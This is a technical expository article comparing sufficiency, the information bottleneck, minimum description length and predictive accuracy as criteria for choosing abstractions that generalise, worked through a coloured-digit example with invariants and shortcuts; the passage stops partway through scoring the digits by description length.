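# Sufficiency, minimum description length and predictive accuracy as criteria for choosing abstractions that generalise

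## What it means to choose an abstraction

In statistics and machine learning, an abstraction is a map from inputs to a smaller set of values, which a predictor uses in place of the input. For example, a doctor who estimates breast cancer risk from a single genetic mutation ignores the rest of the patient's history and gives every woman with the mutation the same estimate. Some abstraction is unavoidable, because any real situation has more detail than a predictor can use. The choice of abstraction determines which differences between cases can affect the prediction. It also affects whether the prediction still holds when the data come from somewhere new. Statistics and information theory offer three well-known criteria for choosing an abstraction, which are sufficiency, minimum description length and predictive accuracy.

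### The abstraction and the predictor

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, splits every forecast into two steps. Someone constructs an abstraction of the situation, and a predictor, which is a mathematical function, turns that abstraction into a number. In weather forecasting, the abstraction is a set of measurements, such as temperature and air pressure, and the predictor is the computer model that converts them into a probability of rain. Höltgen's medical example is Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. Presumably, their abstraction was "woman with this mutation" and their predictor was little more than a look-up table of past cases. Doctors who categorised their patients differently could have given her a different number from an equally valid table.

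An abstraction in this sense sorts inputs into cells, and the predictor must treat all inputs in a cell alike. In *Communication Complexity of Universal Features*, Hu, Jayant and colleagues (2026) call the sorter an encoder and the predictor a decoder. In one of their examples, a phone knows its exact position but can send only a few bits to a server, which must later work out whether the phone was inside some region. If two positions produce the same message, the server must give the same answer for both, however good its software is.

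It therefore makes sense to grade an abstraction separately from any particular predictor. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, does this by asking how well the best possible decision rule could do using only the abstraction. A classifier that always outputs the wrong one of two classes is useless as a predictor, but its output is a perfect abstraction by this measure, because a rule that swaps the two answers is always right.

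The line between the representation and the predictor is partly a matter of convention. For Nikolaou, a representation can be a clustering of the inputs, an intermediate layer of a neural network, the network's final output, or the unchanged input. Höltgen makes a similar point about dice, where a forecaster can treat "this die is fair" as an input to the predictor or as part of it. It is important to fix the line before comparing candidates.

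### Information and error

Comparing abstractions requires measuring what information each one keeps and how well a predictor performs with it. Most of the numbers come from a small task in Nikolaou's paper. The input is a whole number from 0 to 7, all equally likely, together with sixteen coin flips unrelated to the label. The label is 1 if the number is 4 or more and 0 otherwise, except that noise flips it 20% of the time when the number is even and 10% of the time when it is odd.

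*Entropy* is the average uncertainty about a quantity, in bits: H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has an entropy of about 0.08 bits. In Nikolaou's task the input has 19 bits, three for the number and sixteen for the coin flips. The *conditional entropy* H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after learning X. In the task it is 0.595 bits, all due to the noise.

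*Mutual information*, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X), is the amount by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. The label in the task is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its entropy is 1 bit and the mutual information is 1 − 0.595 = 0.405 bits. The other 18 or so bits of the input do not help predict the label.

*Log loss* is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave rain a probability of 0.8 has a log loss of 0.32 bits if it rains and 2.32 bits if it stays dry. The lowest average log loss that any predictor can achieve when predicting Y from an abstraction T is the conditional entropy H(Y | T).

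*Zero-one accuracy* is the share of cases in which the predictor's single best guess is right. In Nikolaou's task, the best guess depends only on whether the number is 4 or more, and it is right 85% of the time.

Two forecasters can have the same zero-one accuracy but different log loss, because accuracy ignores confidence. Suppose both always favour the same outcome, one with probability 0.6 and the other with 0.99. Each time that outcome fails to occur, the first incurs a loss of 1.32 bits and the second 6.64. The best abstraction can also depend on which measure is used. In Nikolaou's task, the best guess requires only one bit about the input, namely which half of the range the number lies in. The best probabilities require a second bit, whether the number is odd or even, because the label is more reliable for odd numbers.

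### Two meanings of "generalise"

A predictor that generalises does well on data it was not fitted to. The word covers two quite different achievements.

An abstraction generalises in the weaker sense if it does well on fresh data from the training distribution, which practitioners check by holding out a random part of their data. It generalises in the stronger sense if it also does well when the distribution changes. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, calls test data out of distribution whenever the joint distribution of inputs and targets differs between training and test.

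In a toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than chance on pictures where position no longer matched the category. At least three rules fitted the training pictures, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and further testing on the same layout could not have distinguished between them.

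Learning theory has mostly dealt with the weaker achievement, generalising within the training distribution. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), classical results control the gap between a predictor's error on its sample and its error under the training distribution, and a change of distribution adds a further term. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* that two predictors can fit the training data, have comparable guarantees on the training distribution, and still disagree about everything outside it.

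The severity of the further term depends on what changed. Under *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input stays the same, so a predictor that has learned those probabilities correctly remains correct. Under *concept shift*, those probabilities change, so even a predictor with perfect knowledge of the training distribution can make wrong predictions, and more training data of the same kind will not help.

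### Environments, and two hints about a digit

An *environment* is one setting in which data are collected, with its own probability distribution over inputs and targets. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of formal book reviews and informal tweets, which may share a task but differ in vocabulary and style. People who prepare datasets tend to mix data from different environments. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) cites MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The original images came from different writers working under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would resemble each other. This removed the information about which patterns held for every writer.

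A simple example can test all three criteria. Each case is a handwritten digit in red or green ink, and the target is a label Y, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The input consists of the shape S, which is 1 if the digit looks like a 5 or higher and 0 if it looks like a 4 or lower, and the colour C, which is 1 for red and 0 for green. Shape equals the label with probability 0.75 in every environment. Colour equals the label with probability 0.9 in one training environment and 0.8 in the other, but only 0.1 at test. Given the label, shape and colour are independent, so the probability that both equal the label is the product of their individual probabilities.

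| Environment | Shape right | Colour right | Both right | Only shape right | Only colour right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.675 | 0.075 | 0.225 | 0.025 |
| Training 2 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.600 | 0.150 | 0.200 | 0.050 |
| Training, pooled equally | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.6375 | 0.1125 | 0.2125 | 0.0375 |
| Test | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.675 | 0.025 | 0.225 |

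The numbers come from Coloured MNIST, an experiment that Arjovsky and colleagues ran on real digit images. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces it to two bits of input, and *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) lists the same colour figures of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The change from training to test includes a concept shift, because a red 7 most likely has the label 1 in training and the label 0 at test.

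There are four possible inputs, and fifteen ways to sort four things into cells. Four of these are the candidates:

- colour alone, with two values;
- shape alone, with two values;
- the pair of shape and colour, with four values, which keeps the whole input;
- a constant, with one value, which keeps nothing.

In the running example, shape is deliberately an imperfect guide to the label, so colour carries information about the label that shape lacks, and ignoring colour lowers accuracy on the training distribution. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, observe that most human-labelled data sets are different. People label a digit by its shape, so once the shape is known, colour adds no information about the label.

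### Invariants and shortcuts

An *invariant* is an abstraction whose relation to the target is the same in every environment considered. Arjovsky and colleagues require that a single predictor that takes the abstraction as input be optimal in all the environments. For log loss and a binary label, this means that whenever a value of the abstraction occurs in two environments, the probability that the label is 1, given that value, must be the same in both.

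Shape meets the condition, since a high digit has the label 1 with probability 0.75 in every environment. Colour fails because a red digit has the label 1 with probability 0.9 in one training environment and 0.8 in the other, so no single forecast is best in both. Shape and colour together also fail. A constant meets the condition, because the label is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in every environment, but it doesn't help predict the label. Arjovsky and colleagues make the same point about a regression on no features, which is invariant but predicts very little, so invariance cannot be the only requirement.

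Whether colour counts as invariant depends on the loss. If we used zero-one accuracy instead of log loss, the best rule based on colour would be "guess 1 for red and 0 for green" in both training environments, because 0.9 and 0.8 are both above one half. Colour would then count as invariant across the training data, and only the test environment would show otherwise. Log loss is more sensitive because the best prediction under it changes when the probability changes from 0.9 to 0.8.

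An invariant is relative to a stated set of environments. If the learner had data from only the first training environment, every candidate would be invariant. If the set included a clinic of careless writers, where shape matched the label only 60% of the time, shape would no longer be invariant. No guarantee is possible without some restriction on the set, because Ahuja and colleagues show that for any classifier, some conceivable environment labels every case the opposite way, making the classifier always wrong there. In the running example, the set consists of all environments in which shape is right with probability 0.75 and colour is right with any probability strictly between 0 and 1. Kamath and colleagues prove that only two predictors are invariant over this set, the constant one and one that depends on shape alone, so shape is the invariant worth having.

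A *shortcut* is a rule that fits the training data by relying on a regularity that fails in other environments. In the running example, the shortcut is "guess 1 for red". Geirhos and colleagues use nearly the same definition, and add that which rule counts as the intended one depends on the observer. That seems right, because someone whose future cases all came from the pooled training distribution would have no reason to stop using colour.

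Shortcuts are easy to miss because a model that relies on them can perform excellently on the training distribution. In *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) trained a model to predict how likely one optimisation algorithm is to beat another on a given problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they find, so stretching the scale of those values doesn't change how the algorithms behave. Yet stretching the scale of the test problems reduced the model's R², a score on which 1 is perfect prediction, from 0.85 to 0.23. A model restricted to features that stretching cannot alter scored 0.45 on both scales, which was worse than the first model on the original scale but better on the stretched one.

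Tanaka and colleagues also give a stricter definition than the one above, in which a spurious feature carries extra information about the target during training and none during deployment. Colour in the running example does not meet this definition because it still carries plenty of information about the label at test. A hint that is wrong nine times in ten is exactly as informative as one that is right nine times in ten. The predictor fails because it learned in training to treat red as a sign of 1. A new predictor fitted to labelled test cases could use the colour well, but the learner has no such cases when it makes its choice.

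### The three criteria

*Sufficiency* requires an abstraction to keep all the input's information about the target, so that the best predictor using the abstraction does as well as the best predictor using the whole input. *Minimum description length*, as formulated in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026), favours the model that needs the fewest total bits to state both the model and the data with the model's help. *Predictive accuracy* favours the abstraction whose predictor does best on held-out data, measured by log loss or by the share of correct predictions. In their basic form, all three criteria use a single training distribution. A learner that applies them to the pooled digits can find that colour predicts the target correctly 85% of the time, but not that the figure was 90% in one place and 80% in another.

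## Sufficiency

Ronald Fisher introduced sufficiency in 1920 as a property of summaries used to estimate an unknown number, called a parameter, from a sample of data. A summary is sufficient if it keeps all the sample's information about the parameter. The version used for prediction replaces the parameter with a target, such as the label of a digit.

### Counting heads

Suppose a coin lands heads with unknown probability θ, and ten tosses give seven heads. Each sequence with seven heads has probability θ⁷(1 − θ)³, and there are 120 such sequences. Given that there were seven heads, each sequence therefore has probability 1/120 for every value of θ. The number of heads is sufficient for θ because, once it is known, learning the order of the tosses cannot help anyone estimate θ.

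The *factorisation theorem* turns this reasoning into a general test. A summary T(x) of the data x is sufficient for θ exactly when the probability of the data splits into two factors:

p(x; θ) = h(x) · g(T(x), θ)

The factor h does not involve θ, and the factor g depends on the data only through the summary. For n tosses of the coin, h(x) = 1 and g = θ^T (1 − θ)^(n − T), where T is the number of heads.

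This result depends on the tosses being independent and sharing the same θ. If each toss tended to repeat the previous one, the order would contain information about that tendency, and the count alone would not be enough.

Many summaries of the same data are sufficient. The full record of tosses is one, and so is the pair "heads in the first five, heads in the last five". The total count is *minimal sufficient* because we can compute it from any other sufficient summary. A summary is minimal sufficient if two records share it exactly when the ratio of their probabilities does not depend on θ. For records with k and k′ heads, the ratio is (θ/(1 − θ))^(k − k′), which is independent of θ only if k = k′.

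### When a short summary exists

The count of heads remains a single number however many tosses there are. For a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, two numbers, the sample mean and the sample variance, are enough. Most families of distributions have no summary that stays this short as the sample grows. For the Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped but has much heavier tails than the normal, the minimal sufficient summary is the sorted list of every data point.

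The Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem identifies the convenient cases. As Wentworth explains in *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*, when the data are independent draws from one distribution, a sufficient summary of fixed size exists only if the distribution has the exponential-family form:

p(x | θ) = h(x) · exp(u(θ) · g(x)) / Z(θ)

The summary is then the sum of g(x) over the data points. For the normal distribution, g(x) is the pair (x, x²).

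The theorem needs two conditions. The summary must be a smooth function of the data, since otherwise one could encode many numbers as one by interleaving their digits. The range of possible values must also not depend on the parameter. If the data are uniform between 0 and θ, the largest observation is sufficient, although this family does not have the exponential form.

Wentworth extends the theorem to data points that have different distributions, or that each interact directly with only a few others. Most variables must still have the exponential form, and the size of the summary limits the number of exceptions. He expects most abstractions to fit this pattern in practice. That is a conjecture about the world, and the theorem only covers cases where a small summary exists.

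### Sufficiency for a target

For prediction, let X be the input, Y the target and T an abstraction of X. The abstraction is sufficient if

I(T;Y) = I(X;Y).

Computing T from X cannot create information about Y, so the left side is never larger than the right. The difference is the information about Y that the abstraction loses, and it equals the extra log loss of the best predictor that uses only T.

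All inputs in a cell get the same forecast. There is no loss if they all have the same P(Y | X), because that forecast is then right for each of them. If their P(Y | X) differs, the best available forecast is an average of their distributions, and there is a loss because this average is more uncertain than those distributions are on average. An abstraction is therefore sufficient exactly when inputs in the same cell always have the same P(Y | X), leaving aside inputs that never occur.

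The minimal sufficient abstraction merges all inputs that have the same P(Y | X). In *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000) state that no other partition of the inputs leaves less uncertainty about the target, and that no partition that predicts equally well has lower entropy. They also note that the philosopher Wesley Salmon had proposed the same grouping in his work on scientific explanation, apparently without anyone connecting it to sufficient statistics.

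In Nikolaou's number task, this grouping reduces the 19 bits of input to four equally likely cells, or 2 bits.

### Scoring the digits

In the running example, both hints are right for a red high digit if its label is 1, and both are wrong if its label is 0. On the pooled training data, the probability that its label is 1 is 0.6375 / (0.6375 + 0.0375) = 0.944. The same calculation gives 0.654 for a red low digit, 0.346 for a green high digit and 0.056 for a green low digit. Because all four probabilities differ, putting any two of these inputs in the same cell would lose information about the label, so the pair of shape and colour is minimal sufficient.

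| Abstraction | Bits kept about the input | Bits kept about the label | Bits lost about the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 1.910 | 0.489 | 0 |
| Colour alone | 1.000 | 0.390 | 0.098 |
| Shape alone | 1.000 | 0.189 | 0.300 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.489 |

Keeping only shape, the invariant worth having, loses about 0.30 bits, more than half of the available information, while keeping only colour loses a third as much. A learner who insists on sufficiency therefore keeps colour, the shortcut, and a learner who ranks the one-bit abstractions by how close they are to sufficient puts colour first.

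If colour gave no information about the label beyond shape, as Ahuja and colleagues expect of most human-labelled data, inputs with the same shape but different colours would have the same P(Y | X), and shape alone would be minimal sufficient. Minimal sufficiency removes a shortcut only when the shortcut is redundant on the training distribution.

The pair is also minimal sufficient at test, where the four probabilities again all differ from one another. But their values have changed, and a red high digit now has label 1 with probability 0.25 instead of 0.944. Sufficiency concerns which inputs an abstraction keeps separate, so it does not guarantee that forecasts learned for those inputs will remain correct.

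### The information bottleneck

Exact sufficiency is often too strict to be useful. In rich data, almost every input has a slightly different P(Y | X), so grouping inputs by P(Y | X) merges almost none of them. The review *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) says that Tishby and his co-authors developed the information bottleneck because most distributions lack exact minimal sufficient statistics. Taken literally, this is too strong, since for discrete data the grouping by P(Y | X) always exists and is such a statistic.

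Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, allowed some loss in return for a shorter summary. Earlier theory of lossy compression required the user to specify in advance how bad each kind of error was. For speech, that would mean knowing which components of the sound matter to a listener, and nobody knows this in enough detail. Tishby and colleagues instead named a second variable, such as the transcript, and counted as relevant whatever information the sound contained about it. Their method chooses T to minimise

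I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The first term, I(X;T), is the number of bits the abstraction keeps about the input. If each input is always assigned to one fixed cell, this equals the entropy of the abstraction, H(T). The method also allows random assignments, and then I(X;T) is smaller than H(T) because some of the variation in T is noise. *The deterministic information bottleneck* (Strouse and Schwab, 2016) replaces the first term with H(T), which penalises the size of the representation itself.

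The second term is the information kept about the target, weighted by β. When β is 0, this term vanishes and the best abstraction is a constant. As β grows without limit, the solution approaches the minimal sufficient abstraction. In between, according to Shalizi and Crutchfield, the method gives up 1/β bits of predictive information for each bit of input information it discards. They call both the linear trade-off and the value of β ad hoc. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) acknowledges that the original choice of mutual information seems to have come from intuition, and that a connection to a well-posed coding problem appeared only later.

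The best assignment satisfies

p(t | x) = p(t) · exp(−β D[p(y | x) ‖ p(y | t)]) / Z(x, β),

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average extra log loss from forecasting with p(y | t) when the truth is p(y | x). An input is thus most likely to join a cell whose forecast suits it. The cell forecasts depend in turn on which inputs belong to the cell, so the algorithm alternates between updating the assignments and updating the forecasts. Tishby and colleagues assume throughout that the joint distribution of X and Y is known, and leave its estimation from a sample to learning theory.

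Of the four candidates for the digits, the constant scores best on the objective when β is below 2.56, colour alone from 2.56 to 9.24, and the pair above 9.24. If we allow all fifteen ways of sorting the inputs, a three-cell abstraction that merges red low with green high is best between 7.70 and 14.41. Shape alone is never best at any β, because it uses one bit, the same as colour, but keeps less information about the label. Tightening the bottleneck on pooled data therefore removes the invariant before the shortcut, which is one reason to combine the bottleneck with a separate invariance requirement.

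### Sequences and causal states

When the target is the future of a sequence, the input is everything observed so far. Shalizi and Crutchfield's *Computational Mechanics* puts two pasts in the same *causal state* if every possible future has the same probability given either past. This again groups inputs by P(Y | X). The paper proves that causal states are sufficient and minimal, and that any equally predictive and equally simple set of states is essentially the same set. The entropy of the causal states, known as the *statistical complexity*, is the average amount of memory about the past that optimal prediction requires.

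Suppose a lighthouse repeats the pattern off, off, on. To predict only the next signal, an observer needs to group pasts into only two cells, because the light will be off after an "on" or the first "off", and on after the second "off". But the two pasts followed by "off" lead to different signals one step later. Predicting the whole future therefore takes three causal states and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of memory, compared with 0.92 bits for the next signal alone. Minimality always depends on the prediction target, and *Computational Mechanics* describes causal states as optimal for the hardest target, futures of every length.

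An observer who starts watching and sees one "off" does not yet know which of the two it was. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026), which applies the theory to rows of magnetic spins, calls this a *transient state*, a condition that occurs only before the observer has synchronised with the process.

The theorems assume that the exact probabilities are known and that the process is stationary, meaning its statistics never change over time. Stationarity excludes the kind of change that makes the coloured digits difficult.

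### Abstractions for making decisions

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The usual model is a *Markov decision process*, in which each action produces a reward and moves the agent to a new state with some probability. A state abstraction merges states, and it needs to preserve whatever the agent requires in order to act well. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, ordered five types, from the one that preserves most to the one that preserves least. Each merges two states only if they share the following:

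- the same rewards, and the same chances of moving to each group of states, for every action;
- the same long-run reward from every action, under every way of behaving afterwards;
- the same long-run reward from every action, if the agent behaves optimally afterwards;
- a best action in common, with the same long-run reward;
- a best action in common.

An agent that plans with any of the first four can still find a policy that is optimal in the original problem. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2022) recounts that the last type offers no such guarantee, even though it preserves the best action in every state. For example, a fork might lead to two corridors, one with a large prize at the end and the other with a small one. The best action in both corridors is to walk forward, so the last type merges them. The agent then has no reason at the fork to prefer the corridor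 with the large prize.

The third type also works for agents that learn without planning. *Learning Manipulation Skills Via Hierarchical Spatial Attention* (2019), a robotics paper, relies on a theorem by Li and colleagues that Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action, still converges to the true optimal values under such an abstraction. In one of the paper's experiments, the version without any abstraction could not be run for comparison because the system ran out of memory.

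Exact merging has the same problem here as in prediction. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) point out that it can't merge anything in environments where no two situations are exactly alike, and they study approximate merging instead.

### A summary for one target can fail another

The unchanged input is sufficient for any target, so sufficiency alone gives a learner no reason to discard anything. That reason has to come from minimality, which requires discarding whatever is irrelevant to the stated target. But the discarded information may matter later.

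Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning*, studied this problem in networks that learn from unlabelled data. Contrastive learning takes two views of the same thing, such as two random crops of a photograph, and trains a network to give them matching representations. Each view serves as the target for the other, so a minimal sufficient representation keeps only what the views share. Wang and colleagues prove that the information this representation loses about a later task equals the information about the task that the first view has and the second lacks. If the views are a video and its soundtrack, for example, the shared information may be enough to identify a person but not to track an object across the screen.

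They tested the idea by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded the network for keeping more of the input, for instance by making it reconstruct the original image. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and then fitted a simple classifier to the frozen representation. With a method called SimCLR, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was almost the same with the reconstruction term (85.78%) as without it (85.76%). The term raised accuracy from 42.81% to 54.16% on flower photographs and from 92.41% to 95.84% on traffic signs. Without the extra term, longer training improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 but reduced average accuracy on the other datasets.

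The results fit the theory but do not isolate information as the cause. Wang and colleagues did not measure how much information the representations kept, and assumed that they kept more when the new term had a larger weight. Accuracy fell when the weight was too large, which they attribute to noise. The extra information helped less reliably when they trained networks on labels. In that setting, reconstruction raised accuracy on flowers from 46.14% to 49.05% but lowered it on textures from 34.10% to 32.77%.

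It can therefore make sense to keep more than the minimum information when new targets are likely, or less when the learner might rely on shortcuts. Sufficiency and minimality cannot determine which concern matters more, because both are defined for a given target and distribution.

### Measuring information in a network

Checking whether a trained network has found a minimal sufficient abstraction requires estimating the information in its layers, but direct estimates of I(X;T) are often misleading. Most trained networks are deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activity. If the 60,000 training images of MNIST all produce different activity in some layer, that layer keeps log₂ 60,000 ≈ 15.9 bits about which image it was, the maximum possible, even if the differences are too small for later layers to use. With continuous inputs, the mutual information is typically infinite.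 Researchers can get finite and varying estimates by rounding the activity or adding noise, but the estimates then depend on how much they round or how much noise they add.

This difficulty affected a well-known claim about deep learning. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued in 2017 that networks first capture the information relevant to the label and then compress away the rest. *Neural spikes as rare events* (2023) cites a 2019 reply in which Saxe and colleagues argued that the result was particular to the original set-up.

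In *When sufficiency is insufficient*, Kalburge and Lengyel (2025) use probes instead of estimating mutual information. The probes in their *functional information bottleneck* are separate networks trained to read a given quantity from a layer's activity. A probe measures what another network could extract, which is closer than mutual information to what matters for prediction.

### Sufficient but not minimal

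Kalburge and Lengyel investigated whether small networks trained on estimation tasks learn to represent probabilities internally. In one task, a network must estimate a hidden quantity from two noisy signals, giving more weight to the more reliable one. Earlier researchers had trained a network on two signals, frozen it, and attached it to a larger network that also received a third signal. The combined network performed optimally, which seemed to show that the frozen part represented both an estimate and its uncertainty.

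Kalburge and Lengyel point out that a "copycat" that passed on its inputs unchanged would succeed equally well, since the inputs are trivially sufficient. They therefore trained one probe to recover the correct probability distribution over the hidden quantity (the posterior) and another to reconstruct the inputs. If a representation is minimal and sufficient, the first probe should succeed and the second should fail. For comparison, they built a copycat and an ideal network whose activity encoded only the posterior.

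On the two simpler tasks, combining signals and adding two hidden quantities, the posterior could be recovered satisfactorily from the trained networks. But in most conditions the inputs were about as easy to reconstruct from these networks as from the copycat, so the networks had mostly recoded their inputs without compressing them. On a third task, tracking a moving quantity over 40 time steps, the networks discarded some information about older measurements, though much less than the optimal method does. The posterior was also considerably harder to recover from them than from either comparison network. Shrinking the hidden layer from 13 units to 5 did not produce a minimal code.

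The networks were small and trained on artificial tasks, chosen because the correct posterior is known exactly. The training objective, squared error, is minimised by predicting the posterior mean, so it put little direct pressure on the networks to encode the rest of the posterior. Even so, the result shows that good performance and a decodable answer are not enough to identify what a network represents.

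An experiment by Kalburge and Lengyel also weakens the case that generalising requires minimality. They trained some networks on only two of five noise or signal-strength settings and tested them on the others. Performance stayed close to optimal when the new settings lay between the training settings, and declined only mildly when they lay outside.

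## Minimum description length

Sufficiency is defined on the joint distribution of inputs and targets, but a real learner has only a finite sample. An abstraction with many cells can fit chance patterns in that sample. Minimum description length (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, addresses this problem by counting the bits needed to describe the model as well as its errors.

Minimum description length relies on the fact that any regularity in data can shorten their description. Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives the example of a 10,000-bit sequence that repeats 0001. A one-line program that prints the pattern 2,500 times describes it. The shortest program that prints the results of 10,000 fair coin tosses almost certainly has to contain the whole sequence.

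### Code lengths are probabilities

Suppose a sender transmits a series of letters as 0s and 1s, with no separators. If the codewords are 0 for a, 10 for b and 01 for c, the receiver cannot tell whether 010 means "ab" or "ca". A *prefix code* avoids this problem because no codeword is the beginning of another. With 0 for a, 10 for b and 11 for c, the receiver always knows where each codeword ends.

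Short codewords are scarce in a prefix code. Once 0 is a codeword, no other codeword can begin with 0, so that one letter uses up half of all possible strings. In general, a codeword of length L uses up a share 2^(−L), and the shares cannot overlap. The lengths must therefore satisfy the *Kraft inequality*:

Σ 2^(−L(x)) ≤ 1

Conversely, for any lengths that satisfy the inequality, there is a prefix code with those lengths. The numbers 2^(−L(x)) behave like probabilities because they are nonnegative and sum to at most 1. Every code therefore corresponds to a probability distribution, and every distribution P corresponds to a code with lengths L(x) = −log₂ P(x). In the code above, a has probability 1/2, and b and c have probability 1/4 each. Real codewords have a whole number of bits, so these lengths may need rounding. When a long sequence is encoded as a whole, its length is rounded only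 once, which adds at most 1 bit. Grünwald ignores this difference.

The code length −log₂ P(x) is also the log loss of a forecaster who uses P, so compressing data well is the same task as forecasting them well under log loss. If the data come from P, the code built from P has the shortest average length, and a code built from another distribution Q averages D[P ‖ Q] bits longer.

The Kraft inequality also limits how much anyone can compress data by luck. At most 2^(n − k) sequences of n tosses can have codewords of n − k bits or fewer. If the coin is fair, any given code therefore saves k bits or more with probability at most 2^(−k). This bound holds only if the sender chose the code before seeing the data. A sender who has already seen the data can always design a code that gives the observed sequence the one-bit codeword 1.

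### The two-part code

Rissanen's original version first states a hypothesis H and then states the data D using the code that H implies. The learner chooses the H that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H), where L(D | H) = −log₂ P(D | H).

Grünwald's standard example is fitting a polynomial to a set of points. A polynomial of degree n − 1 can pass through all n points, which leaves no errors to describe, but it has n coefficients to state. A straight line has two coefficients but may leave large errors. The combined description of coefficients and errors is usually shortest for a polynomial of some degree in between.

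If 100 coin tosses give 70 heads, a description that assumes a fair coin takes 100 bits. If the code instead gives heads a probability of 0.7, each head takes 0.515 bits and each tail takes 1.737 bits, so the tosses take 88.1 bits. The receiver also needs to know the 0.7. There could have been any number of heads from 0 to 100, so stating the number exactly takes log₂ 101 ≈ 6.7 bits, for a total of 94.8 bits.

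Stating the number exactly uses more bits than necessary. If the sender rounded 0.7 to 0.75, encoding the tosses would take only 0.9 bits more. An estimate from n tosses is uncertain by roughly 1/√n, so the sender needs to choose among only about √n values, which takes log₂ √n = ½ log₂ n bits. For 100 tosses that is 3.3 bits, and the total falls to about 91.5, leaving aside a small constant. By the same reasoning, describing a model with k parameters requires about (k/2) log₂ n bits.

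While −log₂ P(D | H) is the natural code length for the data, there is no equally natural code for hypotheses. Grünwald reports that, for many families of models, any code that stays the same for all sample sizes eventually leads to the true hypothesis. But a code that changes with the sample size can fail completely. For a sequence of n symbols, for instance, the code could include only models that predict each symbol with certainty from all the earlier ones. The learner would then select a model that reproduces the sample exactly, however large the sample was.

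Even with a fixed code, the choice of code can determine which hypothesis MDL selects on a small sample. *The Minimum Description Length Principle (MDL)*, a set of research notes last updated in 2025, lists this as one of two reasons to doubt the method. The other is that MDL may not do much better in practice than other complexity penalties, or sometimes even than fitting with no penalty.

### Codes that do not state the parameter

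Later versions of MDL avoid the need to choose a precision for each parameter. The *normalised maximum likelihood* code starts by finding, for every possible data set, its probability under the parameter value that fits it best. These probabilities add up to more than 1, so the code divides each by their sum:

P(x) = P(x | θ̂(x)) / Σ P(y | θ̂(y)),

where θ̂(x) is the best-fitting parameter for x and the sum runs over all possible data sets y.

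For two tosses, the coin that best fits each sequence gives it a probability of 1 if it is two heads or two tails, and 1/4 if it is mixed. These four probabilities sum to 2.5, and dividing each by the sum gives the code's probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, call the logarithm of the sum the model's complexity. It is zero for a model with a single distribution and grows as the model gains distributions that fit other data sets. For a coin of unknown bias, it is 1.3 bits for two tosses and 3.7 bits for 100.

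The code uses the same number of extra bits for every data set, compared with the model's best fit to that data, so it has no especially bad cases. However, the normalising sum is infinite for many models with unbounded outcomes, including the normal distribution with an unknown mean. The user must then give some parameter values more weight than others, which brings back part of the arbitrariness.

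The *prequential* code predicts each item from the items before it and adds up the log losses. For a coin, the forecaster can use

(heads so far + ½) / (tosses so far + 1)

as the probability of heads. The first toss costs 1 bit, because the forecast is 1/2. If it lands heads, the next forecast is 0.75, so another head would cost 0.42 bits and a tail 2 bits. The added half prevents the forecaster from ever giving an outcome a probability of zero, which would make the total infinite if that outcome occurred. There is no separate charge for the parameter. The learner pays for not knowing it through poor early forecasts.

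| Code for 100 tosses with 70 heads | Total bits |
|---|---|
| Fair coin | 100 |
| Two-part, exact number of heads | 94.8 |
| Two-part, coarser precision | 91.5 |
| Normalised maximum likelihood | 91.9 |
| Prequential | 91.8 |

The last three totals are within half a bit of one another. The normalised and prequential codes both save slightly more than 8 bits, and a saving that large would have probability at most 1/256 if the coin were fair. The prequential total does not depend on the order of the heads and tails. Grünwald and Roos explain that this forecaster is equivalent to a Bayesian who averages over every possible bias, using a standard set of weights called Jeffreys' prior.

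### The digits in bits

To score the coloured digits, suppose the sender and receiver both have the inputs, and the sender must transmit the labels. An abstraction with k cells needs k parameters, because the receiver must know the probability of label 1 in each cell. For n digits from the pooled training data, the expected description length is about

n · H(Y | T) + (k/2) log₂ n.

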